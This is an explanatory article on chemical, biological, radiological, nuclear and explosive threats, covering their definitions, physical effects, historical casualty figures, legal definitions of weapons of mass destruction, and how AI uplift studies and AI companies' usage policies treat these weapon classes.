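# Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear and Explosive Threats, and Why AI Misuse Raises Concern About Mass Casualties

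## What are CBRNE threats?

CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive, five kinds of material and device that can injure or kill many people at once. The term comes from armed forces, emergency services and counter-terrorism planners. AI companies have since adopted the shorter form CBRN, which leaves out explosives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of such companies, counts CBRN threats among the dangers on which the industry agrees, alongside advanced cyber threats and AI systems that act with a high degree of autonomy. The worry is that a general-purpose AI system can explain chemistry and biology to anyone who asks, including information that has harmful uses.

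### The five classes

Chemical threats are toxic substances that harm the body through chemical reactions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans their use as weapons. The treaty counts a chemical as toxic if its action on life processes can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them temporarily, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* The best-known examples choke the lungs, blister the skin, stop cells from using oxygen or disrupt the nerves. Chlorine, which chokes the lungs, is a basic product of the chemical industry, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War.

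Biological threats are either microbes that cause disease or toxins, which are poisons that living organisms make. Microbes can multiply inside a victim, and some spread from person to person. Toxins do neither, but a tiny amount may be enough to kill. The bacterium that causes anthrax, for example, forms tough spores that survive for many years. People can also catch anthrax naturally from infected animals or animal products.

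Radiological threats involve spreading radioactive material, or placing it where people will receive a dose, without a nuclear explosion. A dirty bomb, for example, uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such material for hospitals and industry, calls the dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption". According to its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* (2022), most would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and the explosive would do more bodily harm than the radioactivity. No one had ever detonated a dirty bomb as of 2022, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). Radioactive material can also harm people who never learn that it is there, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calls an object that does this a radiological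 exposure device (*Radiological Exposure Device (RED)*).

Nuclear threats are weapons that draw their energy from atomic nuclei, by splitting them (fission) or joining them (fusion). The only ones used in war are the bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. People often confuse nuclear weapons with radiological ones because both involve radioactive material. In *The Vocabulary of Terror*, the former emergency planner Joseph Cahill distinguishes the two by their energy source, since a dirty bomb's blast comes from a conventional explosive rather than from atomic nuclei. The NRC describes a nuclear explosion as millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb.

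Explosives are materials that release hot, high-pressure gas so fast that its expansion does damage. Quarries, road builders and demolition crews use explosives such as dynamite. Explosives are the most ordinary of the five classes, and they need no poison, germ or radioactive source.

The classes overlap. A dirty bomb is both radiological and explosive. The OPCW treats toxins as both chemical and biological weapons when someone uses them in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ricin comes from castor beans, but it is one of the two toxins that the convention lists by name.

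### From ABC to CBRNE

The acronym CBRNE developed from shorter ones. Military planners wrote ABC, for atomic, biological and chemical, in the 1940s and 1950s. NBC, with "nuclear" in place of "atomic", was the usual form from the 1960s to the 1980s. CBRN followed in the 1990s, with an R for "radiological" added because of fears about dirty bombs, which did not fit well under "nuclear". Institutions adopted the new term at different times. The Canadian Armed Forces switched from NBC to CBRN only in July 2005, citing the dirty bomb as the reason.

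The E was added in the 2000s, as improvised bombs became a central concern for armies and police. Cahill explains that CBRNE appealed because it was the only label that covered every threat on his list. The main competing term, "weapons of mass destruction", has its own legal history. It was already common among emergency responders and reached the general public through news coverage of Iraq.

The meaning of the E is less settled than that of the other four letters. Cahill uses it for conventional explosives in general. *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a report by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, spells it out as "high yield explosives", which would exclude a small charge. The European Union's official reference work, *EU CBRNe Glossary* (Goulart De Medeiros, Lequarre and colleagues, 2022), has a lower-case e in its title, and its entry for "CBRNE" defines only the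 first four letters. Chin notes that writers "sometimes" include explosives.

AI research mostly leaves out explosives. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested one AI developer's concern across four domains, which did not include explosives. A finding about CBRN threats therefore may not apply to explosives.

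### Harmful agent, weapon, accident

The harmful agent is the toxic chemical, microbe, toxin or radioactive material that does the damage. Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on the purpose it is used for. Chlorine shows why the Chemical Weapons Convention needs this rule. Waterworks and factories depend on chlorine, so a complete ban would be impractical, but the gas has a long record of killing people, so the treaty also has to cover its use as a weapon. *What is a chemical weapon?*, published by the arms-control site The Trench while the OPCW was investigating an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, says that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism, or in any other deliberate attempt to hurt a person or animal.

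Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose the treaty permits, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The chemical does not have to appear on the treaty's lists, so the rule also covers substances not yet invented. The ingredients of a toxic chemical and a specially designed delivery device can each count as a chemical weapon, even if they are never brought together.

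Definitions of a biological weapon differ in how they treat the delivery mechanism. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes such weapons as generally having two parts, a harmful agent prepared for use and a mechanism for delivering it. Goulart De Medeiros and colleagues count the organism or toxin as a weapon even without the mechanism, provided that its type and quantity have no peaceful justification. This broader definition suits a ban because police and inspectors can act before anybody has built a device. The two-part definition is a better guide to how hard an attack would be, because someone who possesses a dangerous microbe has done only part of the work. Gupta and colleagues accordingly have experts grade production and deployment as separate elements of a plan.

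Purpose also separates an attack from an accident. One definition on CIPedia, an online glossary for people who protect infrastructure, covers both accidental and deliberate CBRN releases, while the EU glossary's entry emphasizes malicious use. In practice, the label tends to imply intent. Responders who treat an event as a CBRN incident rather than an ordinary hazardous material spill assume it was deliberate and preserve the evidence.

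The best-known radiological accident happened in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. According to HSToday, a US homeland-security news outlet, thieves stole a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic, and the case is one of many in which people handled discarded radioactive sources without knowing what they were, sometimes with serious injuries or deaths. Because the exposure was accidental, the case shows what a radioactive source can do to people but is little evidence of how often anyone would try to use one as a weapon.

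Biology adds a third possibility, the natural outbreak. Anthrax infects livestock and the people who work with them, and state weapons programmes have also worked with it. UNODA warns that it would be difficult to establish whether a suspicious outbreak was caused by nature, an accident, sabotage, or an act of war or terrorism, and it points to past false accusations of biological attack. Specialists divide protective work into biosafety and biosecurity, and a laboratory can be good at one but poor at the other. Biosafety covers measures against unintentional exposure and accidental release, while biosecurity covers measures against theft, diversion and misuse.

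### How many casualties are "mass" casualties?

There is no agreed number of casualties at which an attack becomes a mass-casualty event. Goulart De Medeiros and colleagues define casualties as people killed or injured, physically or mentally, by a CBRNE accident or incident. A count of 100 casualties could therefore include anywhere from no deaths to 100. According to the OPCW, chemicals that blister the skin cause many casualties, but only a small share of them die.

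Gupta and colleagues required every attack scenario in their study to aim for at least 100 casualties. This minimum also affected the results, because expert graders estimated the probability that each written plan would reach its casualty goal. With a higher goal, the same plans would presumably have received lower probabilities. Gupta and colleagues present 100 as their own choice, and ask anyone who runs a similar study to define the scope of the weapons before starting.

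Chin's definition of catastrophic risk concerns much larger harms, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. That death toll is tens of thousands of times the Amazon study's minimum, which counts injuries as well as deaths. Because both works discuss AI and CBRN, readers could easily confuse the two scales of harm. Evidence that an AI system helps people plan an attack with a hundred victims would be only weak evidence about the chance of an event that kills millions, which might require a different harmful agent and very different skills and resources.

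### The AI terms

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model from two years ago may be unremarkable today, so a test of it can understate what people can do with a current one.

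The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut off users. The developer has no such control over an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in ability.

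An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, with little or no human help. Specialists in chemical and biological weapons also use "agent" to mean the poison or germ, so "harmful agent" helps avoid confusion in texts that cover both subjects.

### The question for AI

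Poisons, pathogens and bombs existed long before language models, and so did textbooks and search engines. Gupta and colleagues therefore compare people who use a model with people who have only public tools such as internet search. They aim to measure the extra ability that the model provides, which researchers call uplift.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which models the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, considers whether AI help with planning would raise the number of attempts, by bringing an attack within reach of more people, or the success rate, by helping attackers carry it out better. Many incompetent attempts might kill few people, while a small rise in competence among those already determined to try could kill many. It is also possible that AI advice does little to ease the hardest parts of an attack, in which case neither the number of attempts nor the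 success rate would change much. Assessing whether, and how much, AI changes who can cause harm on this scale has to start with what each class of threat can physically do.

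## How can each kind of threat harm many people at once?

Most harmful things get weaker as they spread. A toxic gas thins out as it mixes with air, and a blast wave loses force with distance. A contagious disease can instead grow as it spreads, because each person infected may pass the microbe to others. Contagion and the enormous energy of nuclear weapons account for most of the difference between threats that can kill dozens of people and threats that could kill millions.

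### Chemical threats

Victims of a toxic chemical may have several kinds of symptoms at once, and doctors must identify at least the type of chemical to treat the injury properly, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service.

The severity of an injury depends on the dose, the amount that enters the body. For an inhaled gas, toxicologists roughly estimate the dose by multiplying the concentration in the air by the time a person spends breathing it, so ten minutes at a given concentration counts the same as twenty minutes at half of it. The estimate is only approximate because the body can break down some poisons or repair their effects, so a slow exposure often does less harm than a quick one, even when the calculation gives the same result for both.

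Dilution usually protects people from a toxic gas. When a cloud doubles in length, width and height, it fills eight times the volume, so its concentration drops to an eighth. Moving air dilutes gas quickly outdoors, but walls and ceilings slow this down, as they did in the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Leaving the area, ventilating a building and taking off contaminated clothes reduce the harm by shortening exposure or thinning the gas. Chemicals that stay on a victim's skin or clothing can also injure rescuers, but only in the amount that landed on the victim.

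The amount of a toxic chemical released limits how many people it can harm. A given quantity contains a fixed number of harmful doses, and outdoors most of it drifts away without reaching anyone. The two best-known chemical disasters both involved organisations that could handle chemicals on a large scale, an air force and an industrial company.

On 16 March 1988, in the last year of the Iran-Iraq War, Iraqi aircraft dropped poison gas on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Speaking on the anniversary, Fernando Arias, then director-general of the OPCW, called it the most lethal use of chemical weapons against civilians in history (Arias, 2019). Nobody knows the exact toll. The Saudi Gazette reports that a team from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières made an early estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 dead, while a Belgian toxicologist estimated 3,800 dead and 10,000 poisoned. The US consulate in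 Erbil put the toll at over 5,000 dead and 10,000 injured (quoted in Kurdistan Chronicle, 2024).

The other disaster was industrial. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide factory that Union Carbide owned in the Indian city of Bhopal, reaching more than half a million people, according to the German broadcaster DW. Official records list 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries, but survivors' groups dispute those figures, according to the magazine Chemistry World. The welfare commissioner of the state of Madhya Pradesh had counted 15,248 deaths by 1997, survivors' organisations estimate 22,872 by 2010, and Amnesty International estimated that 7,000 to 10,000 people died in the immediate aftermath. The counts cover different periods, and survivors also accuse officials of downgrading some deaths to injuries. Most accounts treat the leak as an accident, but Union Carbide blamed sabotage. The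 company later settled with the Indian government out of court.

By the official count, about 107 people were injured at Bhopal for every one who died. By the consulate's figures, two were injured at Halabja for every one who died. Different poisons and doses probably explain part of the difference. The Bhopal injury count is also about as large as the whole exposed population, so it must include many mild cases. A chemical release can leave far more people needing care than it kills, and hospitals have to cope with all of them at once.

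### Biological threats

Microbes harm people by multiplying inside the body. Some destroy tissue directly, some release toxins, and in many infections the immune response adds to the damage. Because multiplication takes time, days may pass between infection and the first symptoms. A person who breathes in a choking gas knows within minutes or hours that something is wrong, but people infected at the same place and time may have travelled to several cities before any of them sees a doctor.

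Some dangerous microbes, including the bacterium that causes anthrax, do not normally spread from person to person. A deliberate release of anthrax spores, such as the one through letters mailed in the United States in 2001, can therefore infect only the people the spores reach. As with a chemical, the quantity released limits the number of victims.

Contagious microbes have no such limit at the start. Epidemiologists describe their spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people to whom each infected person passes the disease. Suppose that R is 2 and that one person is infected. That person infects two others, who form the first generation of new cases. Those two infect four, the four infect eight, and so on. The number of new cases in generation n is

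R × R × … × R (n times), or Rⁿ.

If new cases double each generation, the tenth generation has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, new cases, bringing the total to 2,047 people infected, including the original case. If each generation takes five days, this takes about seven weeks. If nothing slows the spread, the twentieth generation has more than a million new cases.

Small differences in R, the average number of people each case infects, can greatly change the size of an outbreak. Starting from one case, the tenth generation has about 58 new cases if R is 1.5 and 59,049 if R is 3. If R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out. The expected total number of cases is then 1 ÷ (1 − R), which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. Public health workers can therefore end an outbreak by getting R below 1 and keeping it there, without stopping every infection.

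In a real epidemic, R falls as people become immune or reduce their contacts. The arithmetic above assumes that everyone an infected person meets can catch the disease, but people who recover are often immune for a time, and vaccines can protect others in advance. If R starts at 2 and half the population becomes immune, each case infects only one other person on average and growth stops. For other starting values of R, growth stops when the immune share reaches 1 − 1/R. People who are already ill continue to infect others after that point, and in the simplest textbook model, an unchecked epidemic with a starting R of 2 eventually infects about 80 per cent of the population. If everyone halves their contacts, an R of 2 falls to 1 even without immunity.

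Spread also depends on chance, because some infected people pass a disease to nobody and others pass it to many. Even if this variation comes only from chance, an outbreak that starts from one person with an R of 2, meaning each case infects two others on average, dies out by itself about one time in five. It dies out more often when a few people cause most of the infections. Nobody can therefore tell from the first case whether a contagious disease will die out or spread across the world. An attacker could not control its spread either, or protect allies, family or country from it.

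The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 is the usual example of how many people a contagious disease can kill. Estimates of the deaths run from about 17 million to 50 million, and some researchers have gone higher. The number is uncertain because many countries kept poor records and doctors had no test for the virus. Even the low figure is about 1 per cent of everyone then alive. The pandemic is good evidence of what a contagious microbe can do to a population, but because it was natural, it is much weaker evidence of what a person could cause on purpose. Nobody is known to have started a pandemic deliberately.

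### Radiological threats

Radiation from radioactive material can break molecules inside living cells. Cells that divide often are the most sensitive, so high doses first damage the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and the lining of the gut. The resulting illness, acute radiation syndrome, typically begins with vomiting within hours. Diarrhoea, bleeding, infection and hair loss may follow over days or weeks.

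Scientists measure radiation dose in grays (Gy), a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of the body. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), a Japanese-American institute in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, has studied survivors of the atomic bombs for decades. Its *A Brief Description* (2014) cites a United Nations scientific committee's estimate that about 2.5 Gy kills half of those exposed within 60 days if they get no medical help. With adequate care, the dose that kills half rises to 5 Gy or more.

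A radioactive source can gravely injure a few people at close range or slightly expose a great many, but it is unlikely to do both. Distance, shielding and time all reduce the dose. Radiation from a small source spreads out in every direction, so someone twice as far away receives about a quarter as much. Scattering the material brings more people into contact with it but gives each of them less. Spread evenly over a hundred times the area, the same material gives about a hundredth of the dose at any one spot.

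The 1987 accident at Goiânia followed this pattern. Two people took the source from an abandoned radiotherapy machine and sold its remains to a junkyard. The material glowed blue in the dark, and friends and relatives came to look at it. Some took home fragments the size of rice grains. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources*, about two weeks passed after the theft before anyone recognised the symptoms as signs of radiation exposure. A physicist measured high radiation levels the next day. Twenty people went to hospital. Four died after absorbing roughly 4.5 to 6 Gy or more, and two others with similar doses survived.

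The response was very large compared with those four deaths. Officials screened some 112,000 people for contamination and found it on or in 249 of them, about one in 450. They found significant contamination in 85 houses, evacuated 200 people from 41 of them and demolished seven. More than 700 workers took part in the response. The clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, over 275 lorry loads.

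The IAEA attributed part of this cost to the authorities' decisions. Under strong political and public pressure, they had set contamination limits well below the level at which the benefit of further cleaning would have matched its cost, and the agency traced the volume of waste directly to those limits. The limits were understandable, since residents had just watched neighbours die of something they could not see, but they show that the economic damage from a radiological event depends on how people respond as well as on how much material gets out.

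Goiânia was also among the worst accidents of its kind. The IAEA listed 17 fatal radiation accidents worldwide between 1945 and 1987, with 59 deaths, 29 of them at Chernobyl. The list excludes accidents to patients during treatment, the exposure of people outside the Chernobyl site, and cancers that appeared years later. Even so, it fits the NRC's view that radiation from most dirty bombs would not kill anyone. The NRC's *Dirty Bombs* lists fear and panic, contaminated property and a potentially costly clean-up as the likely effects.

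### Explosives and the cube-root law

An explosion sends out a wave of compressed air, which can rupture eardrums, damage the lungs and throw people against hard surfaces. In a city, most injuries come from the damage the wave does to buildings.

On 19 April 1995 a bomb exploded outside the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City with the force of about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) of TNT, according to the *Mitigation Assessment Team Report* by FEMA, the US emergency agency. The explosion killed 167 people directly, and a volunteer rescuer died after an injury in the ruined building. In *Oklahoma City Bombing Injuries*, Shariat, Mallonee and Stidham (1998) counted another 684 people who survived with physical injuries. They interviewed 494 of the survivors and found that glass had contributed to 38 per cent of the injuries whose cause was known.

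*Physical injuries and fatalities resulting from the Oklahoma City bombing* (1996), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, compared the occupants of the federal building according to whether their part of it had collapsed. In the collapsed part, 153 of 175 people died (87 per cent), compared with ten of 186 (5 per cent) in the rest of the building. All of them were in the building when the bomb went off, so most of the difference came from the collapse. FEMA therefore recommended structural designs already used in earthquake zones, because a tougher frame can lose some of its supports without bringing down the floors above.

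The blast itself weakens quickly with distance, and a simple law describes how its reach grows with the size of the explosion. Imagine the energy spreading through a ball of air. The volume of the ball grows with the cube of its radius, so a ball with twice the radius contains eight times as much air. To produce the same pressure at twice the distance, an explosion therefore needs about eight times the energy. Turned around, the distance at which a given level of damage occurs grows with the cube root of the energy:

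distance₂ ÷ distance₁ = (energy₂ ÷ energy₁)^(1/3)

The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, compared with about 2 tonnes for the Oklahoma City bomb.

- The energy is 15,000 ÷ 2 = 7,500 times as great.
- The damage distance is the cube root of 7,500, or about 20 times as great.
- The damaged area grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 380 times as great.

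Published estimates of the two explosions differ a little from these round numbers, but the conclusion is the same. With 16,000 tonnes for Hiroshima, which is RERF's figure, and 1.8 tonnes for Oklahoma City, the energy is about 8,800 times as great, the distance about 21 times and the area about 430 times. Thousands of times more energy gives only hundreds of times more area because so much of the energy goes into crushing air and rubble close to the centre.

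The law is an approximation that assumes similar explosions in similar surroundings. It leaves out the fact that a large blast wave pushes for longer, which makes some buildings fail at a pressure they would withstand for an instant. It also cannot predict deaths, which depend on how many people are within reach and what is above them. Hiroshima's death toll was more than 800 times that of Oklahoma City, a much larger ratio than the one for area, and blast was only part of the reason.

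### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon releases enormous energy from a very small amount of material. RERF's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* puts the uranium that split in the Hiroshima bomb at about one kilogram, which released as much energy as 16,000 tonnes of TNT. According to RERF, about half of the energy came out as blast, 35 per cent as heat and 15 per cent as radiation.

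The bomb exploded about 600 metres above the city. The blast did catastrophic damage to wooden houses within 2 kilometres of the hypocentre, the point on the ground directly below the explosion, and even many reinforced concrete buildings within 500 metres collapsed. The heat reached further, burning exposed skin out to 3.5 kilometres and fatally burning people without shelter within about 1.2 kilometres. RERF attributes 20 to 30 per cent of the deaths to burns from the flash of heat. Fires then spread through the wreckage, where many people lay trapped.

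Radiation had the shortest reach. According to RERF, the dose halved with every 200 metres from the hypocentre, and survivors received an average of 1 Gy at about 1.1 kilometres and 0.005 Gy at 2.5 kilometres. Deaths from bone marrow damage peaked about a month after the bombing. Researchers cannot neatly separate the causes of death because the people who received the highest doses were also closest to the blast and fire.

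As nuclear weapons get larger, the reach of their blast, heat and radiation grows at different rates. The reach of the blast grows with the cube root of the energy released. Heat weakens with the square of the distance, so in clear air its reach grows roughly with the square root of the energy. Air absorbs the radiation so strongly that each doubling of its strength adds only about 200 metres to its reach. By these rules, a weapon ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb would have a little over twice the reach for blast and a little over three times for heat, but its radiation would reach only about 650 metres farther. Most of the immediate deaths from large weapons would therefore come from blast, burns and fire.

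About 350,000 people were in Hiroshima when the atomic bomb struck, including soldiers and forced labourers from Korea, Taiwan and China. The City of Hiroshima estimates that about 140,000 of them, or 40 per cent, had died by the end of December 1945. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation gives a range of 90,000 to 166,000 deaths within two to four months. The range is wide because the bombing destroyed military personnel records and killed entire families, leaving nobody to report them missing.

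Survivors also developed cancers over the following decades. RERF estimates that radiation from the two bombs had caused about 1,900 cases by 2000, which is around 1 per cent of the number of people who died in the first months in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Lasting contamination was slight because both bombs exploded high in the air, the fireballs carried most of the radioactive material upwards, and the radioactivity induced in soil and buildings gave off nearly 80 per cent of its dose within a day. A nuclear explosion close to the ground would leave much more fallout. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Dirty Bombs* estimates that a nuclear weapon's radioactive cloud could spread over tens to hundreds of square miles, while material from a dirty bomb might reach a few blocks or a few miles.

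### The historical tolls compared

The table below lists one event for each class, except for chemicals, which have two because the deliberate and accidental cases are both well known.

| Class | Event | Deliberate or accidental? | Deaths | Other people affected | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Deliberate, by a state | 2,000 to over 5,000 | About 10,000 injured | Saudi Gazette; Kurdistan Chronicle |
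| Chemical | Bhopal, India, 1984 | Accidental (the company alleged sabotage) | 5,295 officially; up to 22,872 by survivors' count | 568,292 injured, officially | Chemistry World |
| Biological | Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | Neither (natural) | About 17 million to 50 million or more | Hundreds of millions infected | Historical estimates, which vary widely |
| Radiological | Goiânia, Brazil, 1987 | Accidental | 4 | 249 contaminated | IAEA |
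| Nuclear | Hiroshima, Japan, 1945 | Deliberate, by a state | About 140,000 | No reliable count | City of Hiroshima |
| Explosive | Oklahoma City, US, 1995 | Deliberate, by individuals | 168 | 684 injured | Shariat and colleagues |

The events in the table are among the worst in each class, so they show what has been possible but are a poor guide to what is typical. States carried out the two deadliest deliberate attacks listed, and the deadliest event overall was not caused by people.

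### Which classes could kill thousands or millions?

Nuclear weapons can kill a hundred thousand people or more with a single explosion, and a war between nuclear powers could kill many millions. Building one takes a state's resources, mainly because the uranium or plutonium must be produced in large, expensive and conspicuous plants. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) estimates that they hold 12,241 in total, with Russia and the United States holding over 90 per cent. A group without a state's help would have to steal a weapon or the material for one.

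Chemical weapons can kill thousands, as they did at Halabja, but it is hard to imagine a single attack killing millions, because gas disperses and killing more people takes more of it. Even an attack on Halabja's scale took an air force. Toxic industrial chemicals can also cause a disaster without a weapon, as they did at Bhopal, wherever large stocks are kept close to homes. The security and maintenance of chemical plants therefore matter as much as the control of weapons.

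Explosives usually kill up to a few hundred people in one attack, and more when a large building collapses. Much higher tolls have required whole air forces. In March 1945, hundreds of American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night, mostly by fire. Radiological devices are the least likely of the five threats to kill thousands of people, but they could force a city to close and clean entire districts.

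Contagious disease is the only one of these threats that could kill millions without a state's arsenal, because it spreads from person to person and doesn't need bombers or missiles to reach its victims. Such an attack would still be difficult, since someone would have to obtain, produce and release a microbe that spreads well among people, and each step requires skills and facilities that few people have. But the amount of microbe released is a poor guide to how many people will eventually fall ill, whereas the amount of a chemical released limits how many people it can harm.

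## Why are explosives grouped with the other four?

Whether explosives belong with the other four classes depends on what the list is for. They look out of place because an ordinary bomb kills far fewer people than a nuclear weapon or a pandemic can. Disarmament diplomats have mostly left them out, while American prosecutors and many emergency planners have included them. AI companies' rules for users ban help with both bombs and CBRN weapons, but their rules for catastrophic risks do not cover explosives.

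### Two definitions of a weapon of mass destruction

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" originally described ordinary bombs. Its earliest recorded use was in 1937, when the Archbishop of Canterbury lamented the wars in Spain and China, where aircraft were bombing cities. The meaning shifted after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada referred to atomic bombs and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", and the United Nations General Assembly repeated the wording in its first resolution, in January 1946.

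In 1948, the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments needed to settle which weapons it was responsible for, since another UN body already dealt with atomic energy. It defined weapons of mass destruction partly to exclude them from its work. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, quotes the definition, which covers atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect. The definition omits conventional explosives because they remained the commission's responsibility.

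The commission had also heard a proposal based on scale alone. According to TIME's *Armaments*, the American adviser Franklin A. Lindsay suggested counting any invention that could do as much damage as an earthquake, a famine, a flood or a plague. That test could arguably have included a fleet of bombers like the one that burned Tokyo in 1945. The 1948 definition instead sorted existing weapons by type and applied a test of scale only to future weapons. A dirty bomb therefore counts as a weapon of mass destruction even if its radiation kills nobody, while a conventional bomb does not count however many people it kills.

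American criminal law draws the line elsewhere. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. It lists four kinds of weapon:

- any "destructive device", a term that another section defines to include bombs, grenades and mines;
- a weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure people with toxic chemicals;
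- a weapon involving a microbe, a toxin or a carrier of disease;
- a weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

The section sets no minimum number of victims. An offender can go to prison for any term up to life, and can face the death penalty if somebody dies.

Congress passed the section in September 1994, seven months before the Oklahoma City bombing, and a jury later convicted the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, of using a weapon of mass destruction. In 2013 the FBI used the same term for a homemade pressure-cooker bomb at the Boston Marathon, where two such bombs killed three people. Between 1998 and 2004 the section excluded chemical weapons, which Congress had covered in a separate statute, so it covered a pipe bomb but not nerve gas.

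The two definitions differ because the UN commission was dividing up disarmament talks between states, while Congress was giving federal prosecutors jurisdiction and the power to seek heavy penalties. An American charge of using a weapon of mass destruction therefore does not show that the accused could have killed dozens of people, let alone thousands.

### The practical case for the E

Emergency services have a simpler reason to keep the five classes together, since the same people often have to deal with them. Police and firefighters who reach the site of an explosion do not know at first whether the bomb also spread something poisonous or radioactive. They have to check for both, and for a second bomb.

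In October 2004, the US Army activated what is now the 20th CBRNE Command. The command has about 5,500 people and puts bomb-disposal units under the same headquarters as a chemical brigade and three teams that specialise in disabling nuclear sites. A training exercise it ran with the Philippine armed forces in 2014 shows why these units are grouped together. The Philippine bomb squad disarmed vehicles rigged with simulated explosives while the American specialists neutralised a chemical threat.

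Bombs can also carry the other agents. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material, and armies have filled shells and bombs with poison gas since the First World War. Someone who searches a building for only explosives, or only the other agents, could easily miss part of such a device.

The strongest practical argument for including explosives is that attackers use them far more often than the other four. The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from public reports, lists about 180,000 attacks between 1970 and 2017. Explosives were the main weapon in about half of them, while chemical, biological and radiological weapons together account for well under 1 per cent. The shares may have shifted a little since then, but a gap this wide would not close quickly. A police force that trained only for CBRN threats would be neglecting the most common attacks.

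These arguments concern who responds, what equipment the responders need and how often they will use it. None of them depends on explosives being as deadly as the other classes.

### The case for leaving explosives out

The main argument against grouping explosives with the other four is their lower maximum death toll. The October 2017 truck bombing in Mogadishu, one of the deadliest attacks ever made with a single bomb, killed more than 500 people. A nuclear weapon or a contagious disease can kill many times that number. Ranking threats by their worst case puts explosives near the bottom, but it puts radiological devices there too.

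Explosives also have many lawful uses. Mining companies, demolition firms and avalanche-control teams work with them every day, and students learn the underlying chemistry at school. An AI model that refused every question about explosives would be unhelpful to many people with ordinary jobs. But chlorine, which can be used as a chemical weapon, has lawful uses too, so lawful use alone cannot justify leaving explosives out of the group. An AI company could ban harmful purposes rather than particular substances, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

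Explosives are also largely covered by separate laws. International conventions ban chemical and biological weapons outright, even for armies, but armies may lawfully own and use conventional bombs. Governments mostly control civilian explosives through licences, storage rules and limits on sales, so a licensed quarry may buy them. Terrorist bombing has its own international convention, which the United States added to its criminal law in 2002, in a separate section shortly after the one on weapons of mass destruction. Grouping explosives with CBRN weapons can blur these legal differences.

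People built bombs long before AI, so a model may provide little uplift beyond what a determined person could already find. But if bombs are easier to make than the other weapons, a would-be bomber also faces fewer obstacles, and a small amount of help might turn a failed attempt into a successful one. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between a complete novice and someone with military training.

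### How AI policies classify explosives

AI companies usually publish two sets of rules. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A separate framework for catastrophic risks specifies what the company must test for and what protections it must add when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability the company has defined in advance.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved explosives closer to CBRN weapons in its usage policy. Until 2025 the policy named explosives only in a general ban on weapons, according to TechEDT's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The next version put "high-yield explosives" in one clause with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It took effect on 15 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms,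 preserves the wording on its page *Anthropic Usage Policy*. A small homemade bomb might have fallen outside that clause, but the general ban on weapons would still have covered it.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* now bans work on "explosive or improvised explosive devices" in the same clause as the four CBRN classes, with no condition about size. The clause covers design, production, purchase, testing and planning for use. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. Another clause, which applies only to chemical and biological threats, forbids altering a harmful agent to make it deadlier, more contagious or harder to detect.

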